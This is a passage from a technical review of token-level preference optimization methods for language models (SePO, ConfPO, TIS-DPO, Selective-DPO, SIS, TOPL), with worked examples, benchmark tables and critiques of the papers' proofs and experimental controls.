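3. Give every token in the dataset the score log(oracle probability / reference probability), where both models see the prompt and the preceding tokens.
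4. Keep the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected response.
5. Train the larger model, the policy, on those tokens.

The oracle needs only ordinary preference pairs, with no labels for individual tokens. In the main experiments it had about one billion parameters. Yang and colleagues reason that recognising which tokens matter takes less ability than writing good answers, so a weak oracle could guide a much stronger policy.

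The loss in the last step is

−log σ( γ × (average log-probability of the kept chosen tokens − average log-probability of the kept rejected tokens) )

where the policy supplies the probabilities and γ is a constant. Using averages instead of sums removes the direct effect of length. The reference model has no role in this step. The policy still reads the whole response, because each token's probability depends on the ones before it, but the discarded tokens do not enter the loss.

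### A worked example

Suppose a student asks for a reply to a professor about a late assignment. The chosen response is "I am sorry. You will have it Friday." and the rejected one is "I was busy. You can deal with it." If each word and full stop is one token, each response has ten tokens, of which SePO keeps the three shown in bold. The probabilities are invented.

| Chosen | Reference | Oracle | Score | Rejected | Reference | Oracle | Score |
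|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | I | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **am** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 | **was** | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| **sorry** | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | **busy** | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 |
| . | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.11 | . | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| You | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | You | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| will | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.18 | can | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| have | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | **deal** | 0.02 | 0.004 | −1.61 |
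| it | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 | with | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| **Friday** | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.10 | it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| . | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | . | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

DPO made the oracle more likely to apologise and name a day, and less likely to use being busy as an excuse or tell the professor to deal with it. The selection rule picks out those words, but it also keeps "was", whose probability hardly changed, because it takes 30% of the tokens in every response. A response with nothing useful in it therefore contributes the same share of its tokens as a very informative one.

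Suppose the larger policy assigns "am", "sorry" and "Friday" probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average log-probability of −1.40. It assigns "was", "busy" and "deal" probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.01, for an average of −3.30. If γ is 1, the loss is −log σ(1.90), or about 0.14.

Under DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. Under Selective Preference Optimization, the loss on this pair is low before any training because the policy already favours the polite words, so the pair will change the policy little. This could limit redundant training of a strong model, but SimPO, one of the four methods that did badly on HH-RLHF, shares this property.

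### From a response's reward to a token's reward

DPO learns only from judgements of whole responses, so SePO needs a justification for treating the oracle's log ratio as the reward of a single token. Yang and colleagues derive one by treating text generation as a series of decisions, where the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far and the action a is the next token. They assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards r(s, a). The value V(s) is the expected total reward, after the KL penalty, from state s onward under the optimal policy.

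For the ideal policy, with s′ for the state after the token, these quantities satisfy

β log(π(a|s)/ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log ratio therefore combines the token's own reward with the change in what the policy can expect afterwards. When we add this up over a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the value after the last token is zero. What remains is

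sum of the log ratios × β = total reward − V(prompt)

Both responses in a pair have the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels when DPO compares them. Yang and colleagues conclude that the log ratio is itself a token-level reward that fits the judges' preferences.

This is correct for the sum, but V(s′) − V(s) does not cancel at a single token. *From r to Q∗* (2024) proves that token rewards differing only by terms of this kind lead to the same preferences. For instance, the ten scores of the chosen email add up to about 3.1. With β = 1, a reward function that gave all 3.1 to the final full stop and nothing to the other tokens would explain the judge's verdict equally well, and the full stop would then be the key token. *RED* (2024), another method for token-level rewards, uses this freedom to redistribute a response's reward over its tokens without changing the optimal policy.

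The log ratio can still be a sensible way to choose tokens. According to *From r to Q∗*, DPO fits an advantage function, which measures how much a token raises the policy's expected total reward. The word "sorry" can have a large advantage because it leads into a good apology, even if the word itself earns no reward. A token's advantage may therefore be more useful for selecting training tokens than its immediate reward.

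The harder problem is that the oracle learns from a limited number of pairs. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen email by 3, the DPO loss is the same whether the whole increase falls on "sorry" or is spread over all ten tokens. Judgements of every possible response would determine how to divide the increase among the tokens, but a dataset usually has only two responses per prompt, so the division depends on how the network generalises.

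*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) suggests that the scores are informative but unstable. It tracked token scores during ordinary DPO training and compared the fifth of tokens with the largest absolute scores at early and late stages. The overlap was only 56%, though chance alone would give 20%. The scores also varied more between checkpoints where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between uncertainty and variance. SePO takes its scores from one finished oracle and does not correct for this noise, so some tokens could rank highly only because of when training stopped.

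### The claim that a small sample gives a pessimistic estimate

A developer can reduce computation further by training the oracle on a random part of the dataset. Yang and colleagues support this with a theorem that the reward learned from a sample is on average no higher than the reward learned from all the data. They call this a pessimistic estimate.

Their proof starts from the fact that a random sample has, on average, the same composition as the full dataset. They then assume that a policy trained on a sample also has, on average, the same probabilities as one trained on the full dataset. The result then follows because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average.

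The fact about the data does not imply the assumption about the trained policies. Suppose eight judges compare responses A and B, and six prefer A. The difference in reward that fits their verdicts is log(6/2) = 1.10. If we leave out one judge at random, there is a three in four chance of a 5 to 2 split, which gives a difference of 0.92, and a one in four chance of a 6 to 1 split, which gives 1.79. The average is 1.14, so the smaller samples slightly overestimate A's lead on average.

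The policies differ far more. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, DPO gives B a probability of about 0.000017 when trained on all eight verdicts and 0.000079 on average when trained on seven, almost five times as much.

It is also unclear what pessimism would mean when only the differences between rewards matter, because underestimating A's lead over B means overestimating how well B does against A. SePO depends on how tokens rank within a response, and that ranking can be wrong even if every score is too low. The experiments on oracle data, described below, are a much better guide to how small the sample can be.

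### Results on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF

Yang and colleagues compared SePO with DPO and three other methods. IPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't assume preferences can substitute for rewards. RRHF combines a ranking loss with imitation of the chosen responses. SimPO, the method most similar to SePO, also uses average log-probabilities and no reference model, but it trains on every token and requires a minimum margin between the two responses.

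They trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B with each method on UltraFeedback and, separately, on HH-RLHF. In both cases, SePO used an oracle based on TinyLLaMA, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and kept 30% of the tokens. For Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, GPT-4o compared the model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Arena-Hard, UltraFeedback | Arena-Hard, HH-RLHF | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2, HH-RLHF |
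|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| DPO | 13.48 | 10.63 | 13.72 | 7.42 |
| IPO | 13.95 | 9.5 | 14.27 | 6.5 |
| RRHF | 13.84 | 11.7 | 15.94 | 7.82 |
| SimPO | 14.7 | 11.39 | 16.4 | 7.5 |
| SePO | 15.5 | 13.63 | 17.53 | 8.81 |

With HH-RLHF, SePO gained 1.63 points on Arena-Hard and 0.41 on AlpacaEval, while every other method lost points on both. If each comparison were a plain win or loss, the standard error of the starting model's score would be about 1.5 points on Arena-Hard and 1.0 on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gain is well within one standard error, and the Arena-Hard gain is barely larger than one. SePO's lead over the other methods is more consistent, ranging from 1.0 to 4.1 points across all eight comparisons. The results are therefore better evidence that SePO avoided damage than that it found something useful in the old data.

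The choice of dataset also mattered more than the choice of method on AlpacaEval. The worst method with UltraFeedback scored 13.72, while SePO with HH-RLHF scored 8.81. A developer who could get newer preference pairs would gain much more from them than from selecting key tokens.

Response shift probably doesn't explain the difference between the datasets, because UltraFeedback's responses also come from other models, and every method improved LLaMA2-Chat-13B with them. Yang and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF responses as relatively low quality, so the experiment changes quality and distribution together. Preference shift may also contribute, because HH-RLHF includes judgements of harmlessness, while both benchmarks mostly measure helpfulness. A model that learned to be more cautious could therefore lose comparisons even if its writing were no worse.

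Yang and colleagues attribute the other methods' lower scores to over-optimization. But over-optimization typically raises performance before lowering it, and the comparison gives only final scores, so we can't tell whether this happened. If the other methods got worse from the first steps, the cause would be bad supervision. If they improved at first, stopping earlier might have worked as well as selecting tokens.

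The experiment also lacks a run that trains on a random 30% of tokens and a run that applies SePO's loss to all tokens. Without these, we can't tell whether the benefit comes from the loss, from training on fewer tokens, or from the oracle's choices. Training on fewer tokens might have changed the model less, but SePO made the largest gains of any method on UltraFeedback, which counts against that explanation.

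Even if the selection did help by removing irrelevant tokens, it cannot detect wrong preferences, because in this use of SePO the oracle trains on the out-of-distribution data. Its scores reflect what HH-RLHF's annotators liked and don't account for what the stronger policy already does well. If those annotators had preferred evasive answers, the oracle would pick evasive phrases as key tokens.

### How many tokens to keep

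On UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens they kept, trying all 25 combinations of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for the chosen and rejected responses. LLaMA2-Chat-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 8.37 with 10% of each and 14.8 with 50%. Keeping more tokens left the win rate at around 14.7. For the smaller TinyLLaMA-Chat, keeping 30% was about as good as keeping nearly everything.

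They take this as proof that most of the useful signal lies in a limited number of tokens, which is a fair reading. But it also means that the remaining tokens did no noticeable harm. SePO scored about 14.7 when it used almost all tokens, already above SimPO's 13.58, so discarding tokens does not seem to explain SePO's lead on UltraFeedback. The different loss or chance may explain it. Discarding tokens should matter most on HH-RLHF, but the paper has no comparable experiment there.

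Keeping more tokens from chosen responses generally helped, while keeping more from rejected responses often hurt. For TinyLLaMA-Chat, raising the share of tokens kept from rejected responses from 10% to 90% lowered the win rate at four of the five shares tested for chosen responses. Yang and colleagues think this happens because training suppresses good tokens that occur in rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspected a similar problem when their student model got worse after training on pairs in which both responses were better than its own. Selecting tokens from rejected responses may therefore matter more than selecting them from chosen ones.

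SePO had the best length-controlled win rate for all five policies that Yang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. They suggest, but do not test directly, that the filter can drop the token that ends a repetitive or far too long response, so the policy does not learn to stop in the wrong place.

The abstract of Yang et al. (2025) reports up to 60% fewer GPU hours. Leaving tokens out of the loss cannot save much by itself, because the policy still has to process the full response. Doing the final training without a reference model probably saves more. *ConfPO* (2025) lists SePO among the methods that need significant extra computation, because SePO must train an auxiliary model. The next section covers methods that don't need one.

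### Small oracles and incomplete data

To see how weak an oracle can be, Yang and colleagues used the Pythia family, in which models of many sizes share the same training data. They trained oracles of five sizes on UltraFeedback and used each to select tokens for a policy with 6.9 billion parameters. These are the length-controlled win rates for four of the sizes, with DPO for comparison:

| Training of the 6.9B policy | Win rate |
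|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| SePO, 70M oracle | 5.7 |
| SePO, 410M oracle | 13.0 |
| SePO, 1B oracle | 14.3 |
| SePO, 1.4B oracle | 14.8 |
| DPO on all tokens | 12.8 |

The policy did as well with an oracle of 410 million parameters, about a seventeenth of the policy's size, as it did with DPO. This supports the claim that a weak model can guide a strong one. The smallest oracle, however, gave almost no improvement. Its token scores clustered around the middle in a bell shape, while larger oracles gave more tokens very high or very low scores. An oracle that is too small apparently cannot tell the tokens apart well enough.

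This experiment used pairs from UltraFeedback, so it tests a weak selector on fairly good data. The HH-RLHF experiment used a weak selector on poor data, but Yang and colleagues tried only one oracle size there.

The amount of oracle data mattered more than the theorem about pessimistic estimates would suggest. Yang and colleagues trained TinyLLaMA oracles on random parts of UltraFeedback, drew three samples of each size, and averaged the results. LLaMA2-Chat-7B still reached 13.66 with an oracle trained on 70% of the pairs, compared with 14.4 for the full dataset. With less data, the policies eventually became worse than they had been before training:

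| Policy | Share of pairs below which training did harm | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-Chat, 1.1B | 40% | 24,000 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 50% | 31,000 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 70% | 43,000 |

This is the strongest evidence that the choice of tokens matters. The policy, the loss function and the responses stayed the same, and only the oracle changed. For LLaMA2-Chat-13B, that change turned a nine-point gain into a decline.

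It is also a serious weakness for a method meant to reuse old data efficiently. Stronger policies needed better oracles, and more than 40,000 pairs were not always enough. Part of the problem may be that an oracle trained on the full dataset scores responses it has already learned from, whereas one trained on a sample must also score responses it has never seen. If so, an oracle trained on one dataset could do even worse at selecting tokens from another. When the oracle's quality is in doubt, keeping more tokens would be safer, since its mistakes would then have less effect.

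### Mathematics and code

Yang and colleagues also tested the UltraFeedback models on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories. SePO had the best score of the five methods in 70% of comparisons on writing, role-play, general questions and similar tasks, but in only 40% of those on mathematics and coding. With LLaMA2-Chat-13B, it raised the mathematics score from 3.15 to 3.55 out of 10, while DPO reached 4.1 and IPO 4.3. It had the best coding score for the same model, at 3.95. TinyLLaMA-Chat's scores fell slightly in both subjects.

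They suspect that selecting tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. In a solution to an equation, a line that merely copies the previous result may get a low score even though the next step depends on it. The policy still sees that line as context but isn't trained to write it. The explanation is plausible, but with around ten questions per category, the differences could easily be noise.

Another reason to treat the overall MT-Bench scores with caution is that one average doesn't match its category scores. For LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the paper gives an average of 4.48 before training and 6.27 after SePO, an improvement of almost 1.8 points. But the category scores in the same table imply an average of about 5.8 before training, which would reduce the improvement to less than half a point.

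### Later tests of token selection

Some later work tests parts of the idea, though not the HH-RLHF result. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, scored tokens by the difference in log-probability between a reference model and the policy in training. With a policy of 0.5 billion parameters and a reference model of 10 billion, the Arena-Hard win rate depended on the share of tokens as follows:

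| Tokens kept | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18.7 |
| 40% | 22.5 |
| 60% | 20.9 |
| 80% | 19.3 |

These results have a peak, unlike SePO's on UltraFeedback, which suggests that discarding tokens can produce better results than training on all of them, not just equal ones. But selection accounts for only part of the gain. Ordinary DPO, with the small model as the reference, scored 13.4, and distillation from the 10-billion-parameter model without selecting tokens scored 20.3. Dong did not compare the method with SePO. The experiment is also hard to repeat because Dong withheld the names of the models.

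Zhao and colleagues give a reason to doubt fixed token scores. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with weights based on the model's own token scores. When they computed the weights once, early in training, and froze them, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates were 42.3 and 41.2 with labels from two different judges, compared with 41.7 and 40.8 for DPO. When they kept updating the weights, the win rates rose to 47.2 and 50.6. SePO's scores are also fixed, but they come from an oracle that has completed its DPO training, so they should be less noisy than the frozen weights. Zhao and colleagues had each model write its own responses, so their experiment does not show whether updated scores would help with an older dataset such as HH-RLHF.

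## Choosing or weighting tokens with other signals

Selective Preference Optimization scores tokens with a separate oracle model, which requires extra computation and works badly if the oracle was trained on too little data. Other methods use different signals. The probability that the policy gives each token requires the least extra computation, because training already produces it.

### ConfPO and unlikely tokens

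ConfPO averages the policy's probabilities over all the tokens in a response, then keeps each token whose probability is no higher than that average. Its loss has the same form as Selective Preference Optimization's, except that it subtracts SimPO's margin inside σ. ConfPO repeats the selection throughout training because the policy's probabilities change. The share of kept tokens rose from about 40% to 45% in one model and 49% in another.

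The argument for this rule is that less probable tokens tend to have larger gradients. For a token with probability p, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a small p tends to make it large. *ConfPO* reports a strong negative correlation between a token's probability and its gradient size throughout training, and treats large gradients as a sign of a strong learning signal.

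A token with a large gradient would change the model a lot, but the change could be for better or worse. Gradient size also levels off as tokens become less probable. The derivative given earlier, 1 − p, is already 0.9 at a probability of 0.1 and can never exceed 1. By this measure, gradient size separates predictable tokens from the rest but hardly distinguishes a slightly unusual word from a bizarre one.

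Direct experiments support the rule better. The researchers ran SimPO on all tokens, on only high-probability tokens, and on only low-probability tokens. All three models learned to rank the training pairs accurately, as measured on the tokens used to train them. But on AlpacaEval 2, training on only high-probability tokens barely improved the model or made it worse, while training on only low-probability tokens scored higher than training on all tokens.

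They also ran a control that was missing from the tests of Selective Preference Optimization, with the same share of tokens picked at random. These are the length-controlled win rates of two models that had previously had only supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| SimPO, all tokens | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Random tokens | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| ConfPO | 28.9 | 28.3 |

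Choosing tokens by probability clearly beats choosing them at random. Its lead over using all tokens is about one standard error, and the researchers tuned ConfPO's settings but took SimPO's from its original paper. Llama-3's raw win rate rose more, from 25.7 to 32.7, but its answers also became about 50% longer. With DPO, the rule's gains over using all tokens were larger, at 5.2 and 4.0 points.

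### TIS-DPO and pairs of contrasting models

A low probability cannot show whether a word is good or bad. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, judge each token by comparing two models, one that leans towards good responses and one that leans towards bad ones. If these give the token probabilities π⁺ and π⁻, its weight is

w = k × exp( μ × clamp( log(π⁺/π⁻), −0.5, 1.5 ) )

where the clamp moves any value outside the two limits to the nearer one. In the experiments, k is 1, and μ is 1 for chosen tokens and −1 for rejected ones. A chosen token's weight is therefore just π⁺/π⁻, held between 0.61 and 4.48. A rejected token's weight is π⁻/π⁺, held between 0.22 and 1.65. Each weight multiplies the token's term in the DPO loss.

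Liu and colleagues built the two models in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The same model plays both parts, with an instruction to be a harmless or helpful assistant for π⁺ and a harmful or unhelpful one for π⁻. This needs no training.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** One copy of the model imitates the chosen responses and another imitates the rejected ones.
- **DPO.** One copy trains on the preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

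After training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety classifier called Llama Guard judged these percentages of answers to harmful requests to be safe:

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| TIS-DPO with prompts | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| TIS-DPO with supervised fine-tuning | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| TIS-DPO with DPO | 96.7 | 98.7 |

The best version takes about three times as much training as DPO, but running DPO for three times as long raised LLaMA2's figure only to 79.8%. Setting every weight to 1 gave 74.9%, so the gain comes from the weights. Part of it may come from giving chosen tokens much larger weights than rejected ones, which the limits allow, rather than from picking the right tokens. A run with one constant weight for all chosen tokens and a smaller one for all rejected tokens would separate the two effects.

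Random weights gave only 21%, but this control is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues drew the weights from between −0.5 and 1.5, so about a quarter would have been negative and trained the model in the wrong direction. The HH-RLHF results also call for caution, because the safety percentages of the two trained versions (81.4 and 92.6) are exactly the same for LLaMA2 and Mistral, which may be a copying error.

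The weights in token-level importance sampling (TIS) target an imaginary dataset in which the next token always has the same expected reward, whatever came before it. This dataset is unrelated to what the policy itself would write, so the weights do not correct for response shift. Strictly, the importance weight is 1/w. It shrinks the reward at a token relative to the KL penalty, which has the same effect as a larger β there, so w appears in the final loss. The theory requires k and μ to vary with the context, so the claim that the weighting is unbiased does not hold when they are constants.

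The weights may still help with carelessly labelled data. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels in 20% of the pairs, LLaMA2's percentage of safe answers fell by 9.2 points with DPO and by only 3.5 with the best version of TIS-DPO. But random mistakes are easier to overcome than preference shift, where annotators consistently reward something else.

### One response under both rules

Suppose another model wrote this chosen reply to the professor who is waiting for a late assignment: "Salutations! I am sorry. Expect it Friday." The probabilities below are invented. The policy's average token probability is 0.42, so ConfPO keeps every token with a probability of 0.42 or less.

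| Token | Policy | ConfPO | π⁺ | π⁻ | TIS-DPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salutations | 0.01 | keeps | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| ! | 0.60 | drops | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| I | 0.70 | drops | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| am | 0.50 | drops | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| sorry | 0.60 | drops | 0.80 | 0.10 | 4.48 |
| . | 0.30 | keeps | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Expect | 0.02 | keeps | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| it | 0.60 | drops | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
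| Friday | 0.10 | keeps | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| . | 0.80 | drops | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Both rules emphasise "Friday". They differ most on "sorry", which has the largest TIS-DPO weight but which ConfPO drops because the policy was already likely to write it. They also differ on "Expect", which sounds like an order. ConfPO trains the policy to write it more often, while TIS-DPO gives it the smallest weight in the response. TIS-DPO never drops a token, but "sorry" and "Friday" together have about half the total weight.

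### Informative or merely unfamiliar

The "Salutations" example shows a problem with using ConfPO on responses from other sources. When a model trains on its own responses, an unlikely token often marks a point where the answer could have gone another way. In another model's response, a token may be unlikely only because that model has a different style. ConfPO does not distinguish these cases, so in the example a quarter of the tokens it keeps train the model to use an odd greeting.

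The harm also depends on the rejected response. If it too opens with "Salutations", the loss raises the word's probability in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects nearly cancel. Unfamiliar style matters most when the two responses come from different sources, as they usually do in UltraFeedback.

TIS-DPO avoids part of this problem because a word gets a weight of 1 if both models give it the same low probability. But its weights can still reflect style rather than quality. If the writer who likes "Salutations" produced most of the chosen responses, training on those pairs could give the word a π⁺ of 0.03 and a π⁻ of 0.005. The ratio of 6 is above the upper limit, so the greeting would get the same weight as the apology. This is the generator bias that Curci and colleagues described, but applied to single tokens.

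Liu and colleagues suspect that their prompted models worked so poorly because the dataset's responses differ from what the model writes. To test this, they had LLaMA2 write the pairs itself, and the prompted version then reached 68.3% safe answers, compared with 49.8% for DPO. However, the instructions that produced the two responses in each pair also defined π⁺ and π⁻, so the scoring models exactly matched the prompted models that wrote the responses. That is a much greater advantage than familiar style. The version with two DPO-trained models did well on the original dataset, perhaps because both had already trained on its text.

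### A stronger reference model

Dong's Selective-DPO scores each token by the difference between its log-probabilities under a reference model and the policy, flips the sign for rejected tokens, and trains on the highest-scoring 40%. As with TIS-DPO, a token that is equally improbable under both models scores zero.

The reference has to differ from the policy, since otherwise every token would score zero. Dong found that a stronger reference worked much better. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, the Arena-Hard win rate was 17.9% with an instruction-tuned reference of the same size and 26.9% with a 33-billion-parameter reference. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy from the earlier experiment gained 8 points when a 10-billion-parameter reference replaced one of its own size.

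Dong concludes that stronger references select tokens more accurately. But the reference also appears in the DPO loss, whose optimal policy is the reference model's distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. A larger reference therefore gives the small policy a better model to move towards, whichever tokens it trains on. Distillation from the 33-billion-parameter model reached 24.7% without selecting tokens, so selection accounts for at most about 2 of the 9 points. Choosing tokens with the large model but using the small one as the reference in the loss would test Dong's explanation. Dong also found that scores fell on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

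### Why token ratios are hard to multiply

None of these methods corrects for the difference between the policy and the source of the responses, though importance weights can in principle. Each token has a ratio, the policy's probability for it divided by the source's, and the weight of a response is the product of these ratios.

Suppose the old model picks one of two words, A or B, with equal probability at each of 200 positions, while the new policy would pick A 60% of the time. Each A has a ratio of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each B a ratio of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

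| Response from the old model | Product of the 200 ratios |
|---|---|
| 100 A, 100 B | 1.2¹⁰⁰ × 0.8¹⁰⁰ = 0.017 |
| 110 A, 90 B | 1.2¹¹⁰ × 0.8⁹⁰ = 0.97 |
| 120 A, 80 B | 1.2¹²⁰ × 0.8⁸⁰ = 56 |

The last response counts more than 3,000 times as much as the first, although only 20 words differ. The weights average 1, but their squares average 1.04²⁰⁰, or about 2,550, so the variance is also about 2,550. By the usual rule of thumb, 10,000 such responses would be as informative as about four from the new policy. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) warns that a few samples with very large ratios can dominate the average.

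Most reinforcement learning methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio alone, which lowers the variance in the example to 0.04. This weighting corrects the choice of the next token but not the text before it, which still comes from the old policy, as *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) points out. In a response from another model, the hundredth token follows 99 tokens that the policy might never have generated.

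Even single ratios can be unstable. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows by calculation that these ratios vary much more for low-probability tokens, the ones ConfPO trains on.

### Selective Importance Sampling

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, try to avoid using importance ratios for most tokens. Their method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), is for reinforcement learning on responses from a slightly older version of the policy. At each position, SIS finds M, the largest ratio of any possible token. It accepts the actual token with probability equal to that token's ratio divided by M. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and the others keep their ratios as weights.

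In the example, M is 1.2, so SIS accepts every A and two thirds of the Bs. Among the accepted words, 60% are A, just as if the new policy had written them. Li and colleagues conclude that giving these words a weight of 1 introduces no bias. That would be true if SIS discarded the rejected Bs, but it also trains on them with their weight of 0.8. The total weight is then 0.5 for A and 0.5 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.8) = 0.47 for B. Ordinary token ratios would have given the correct values of 0.6 and 0.4, so SIS removes most of the correction along with the variance.

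The method comes with a proof that resetting ratios to 1 tightens a bound on the error. But the bound compares the result with a gradient that contains the same resets, so resetting every ratio would appear to leave no error. Yet in the experiments, training with every ratio set to 1 did worse than the standard method.

SIS nevertheless improved results. Li and colleagues added it to GRPO, a method that scores several responses to a prompt and rewards those above the group's average. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on four mathematics tests:

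| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO with every ratio set to 1 | 47.3 |
| GRPO | 49.1 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.6 |
| GRPO, older responses | 48.6 |
| GRPO with SIS, older responses | 51.9 |

In the last two rows, the policy took 16 training steps on each batch of responses instead of 4. SIS also raised the average for two other reinforcement learning methods and a larger model. Its benefit may come from steadier updates, since the explanation based on unbiased tokens does not hold.

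SIS accepted 80% to 95% of tokens in the mathematics runs because the old and new policies were similar. The acceptance rate at any position is 1/M, where M is the largest ratio, over all possible next words, of the policy's probability to that of the model that wrote the text. If the policy gives some word a probability of 0.3 and the other model gives it 0.01, M is at least 30, and SIS would accept no more than about 3% of tokens there. SIS also requires the other model's probabilities for the words it did not choose, and preference datasets usually store only the text.

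### Telling good tokens from bad ones

In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) train the model to classify another writer's tokens rather than produce them, a method they call Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL). The data are summaries written by a language model, with added factual errors such as "October" in place of "November". A small classifier attached to one of the model's later layers predicts whether each token is correct, and training adjusts the layers below through small add-on matrices. The researchers then remove the classifier, keep the adjusted layers, and let the model write as usual.

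This handles unfamiliar style unusually well because the correct and incorrect tokens appear in the same summary, so the writer's general habits do little to distinguish them.

The researchers trained three models and tested them on 11 summarisation datasets that were not part of the training data. Another model rated how well the source document supported each sentence of a summary, on a scale shown here from 0 to 100:

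| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct summaries | 85.1 | 85.6 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 84.7 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Lowering the probability of incorrect tokens | 83.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| Classifying whole summaries | 84.3 | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| Classifying tokens, all layers adjusted | 85.3 | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| TOPL | 87.3 | 86.2 | 84.0 |

TOPL scored highest for Qwen and Gemma and slightly below one other method for Llama. Its advantage was only a point or two, and it did not always hold on summaries like those in training, where Gemma scored 81.2 with TOPL, 83.7 with imitation and 84.8 with DPO. The rating also doesn't measure whether a summary covers the main points, so a cautious summary can score well. TOPL's summaries were shorter than those from imitation for Qwen and Llama, but slightly longer for Gemma.

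The labels matter. Random labels made Llama and Gemma much worse, and training Qwen on correct tokens alone did worse than training it on a similar total number of correct and incorrect tokens. But Qwen improved over its starting point even with random labels, so some of its gain may have little to do with learning which tokens are wrong.

Ordinary preference pairs have no such labels. The nearest equivalent in the experiment, classifying whole summaries, did worse than TOPL for every model. To use TOPL on an existing preference dataset, a developer would first have to find the errors in each response or insert new ones.

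### Which kinds of shift the experiments tested

Almost all of these methods trained on text that the policy had not written, but few of the experiments examined what difference that made.

| Method | Training responses | Shift that the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | UltraFeedback, and newer pairs for the same prompts | None |
| TIS-DPO | PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF | Dataset responses against the model's own, in one side experiment |
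| Selective-DPO | One existing preference dataset | None |
| SIS | Slightly older versions of the policy | Older against newer responses |
| TOPL | Another model's summaries with added errors | Test datasets unlike the training data |

TOPL's results show that a model can apply what it learned to new documents, but they don't show whether it can learn from poorly matched preference pairs. Selective Preference Optimization is the only token method here that researchers deliberately tested on an out-of-distribution preference dataset, and its gain there was small.

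A more informative experiment would use the same prompts and judge for two sets of pairs, one from the policy and one from other models, and train on each with and without selecting tokens. If selection helped more with the other models' pairs, it would be correcting for their origin. ConfPO beat SimPO by 1.8 and 1.3 points with UltraFeedback's responses, and by 2.1 and 0.3 points for two instruction-tuned models with the newer pairs. These differences are too small, and the models too different, to show that selecting tokens is especially useful for data from other models. The same doubt applies to methods that weight whole pairs, which a later section covers.

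## Choosing whole pairs by their effect on a particular model

Token selection trains on part of every pair. A developer can instead drop whole pairs, usually by keeping only those that a reward model or GPT-4 rates as clearest and using the same selection for every model. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that no single selection suits all models, because a pair that helps one model may harm another.

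### Influence as a dot product

The direct way to value a pair is to train the model with and without it, then compare the results on a validation set, which is a set of pairs kept out of training. With 50,000 pairs, that would take 50,001 training runs. An influence function estimates the same effect from gradients:

influence of a pair = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss)

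The full formula also corrects for the curvature of the loss, but Zhang and colleagues omit this correction because it takes too much computation for large models.

Suppose a model has only two adjustable parameters, and the validation pairs would on average push them in the direction (2, 1). Four training pairs push as follows:

| Pair | Direction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 |
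| B | (1, −2) | 2×1 − 1×2 = 0 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −2×1 + 1×0 = −2 |
| D | (6, −3) | 2×6 − 1×3 = 9 |

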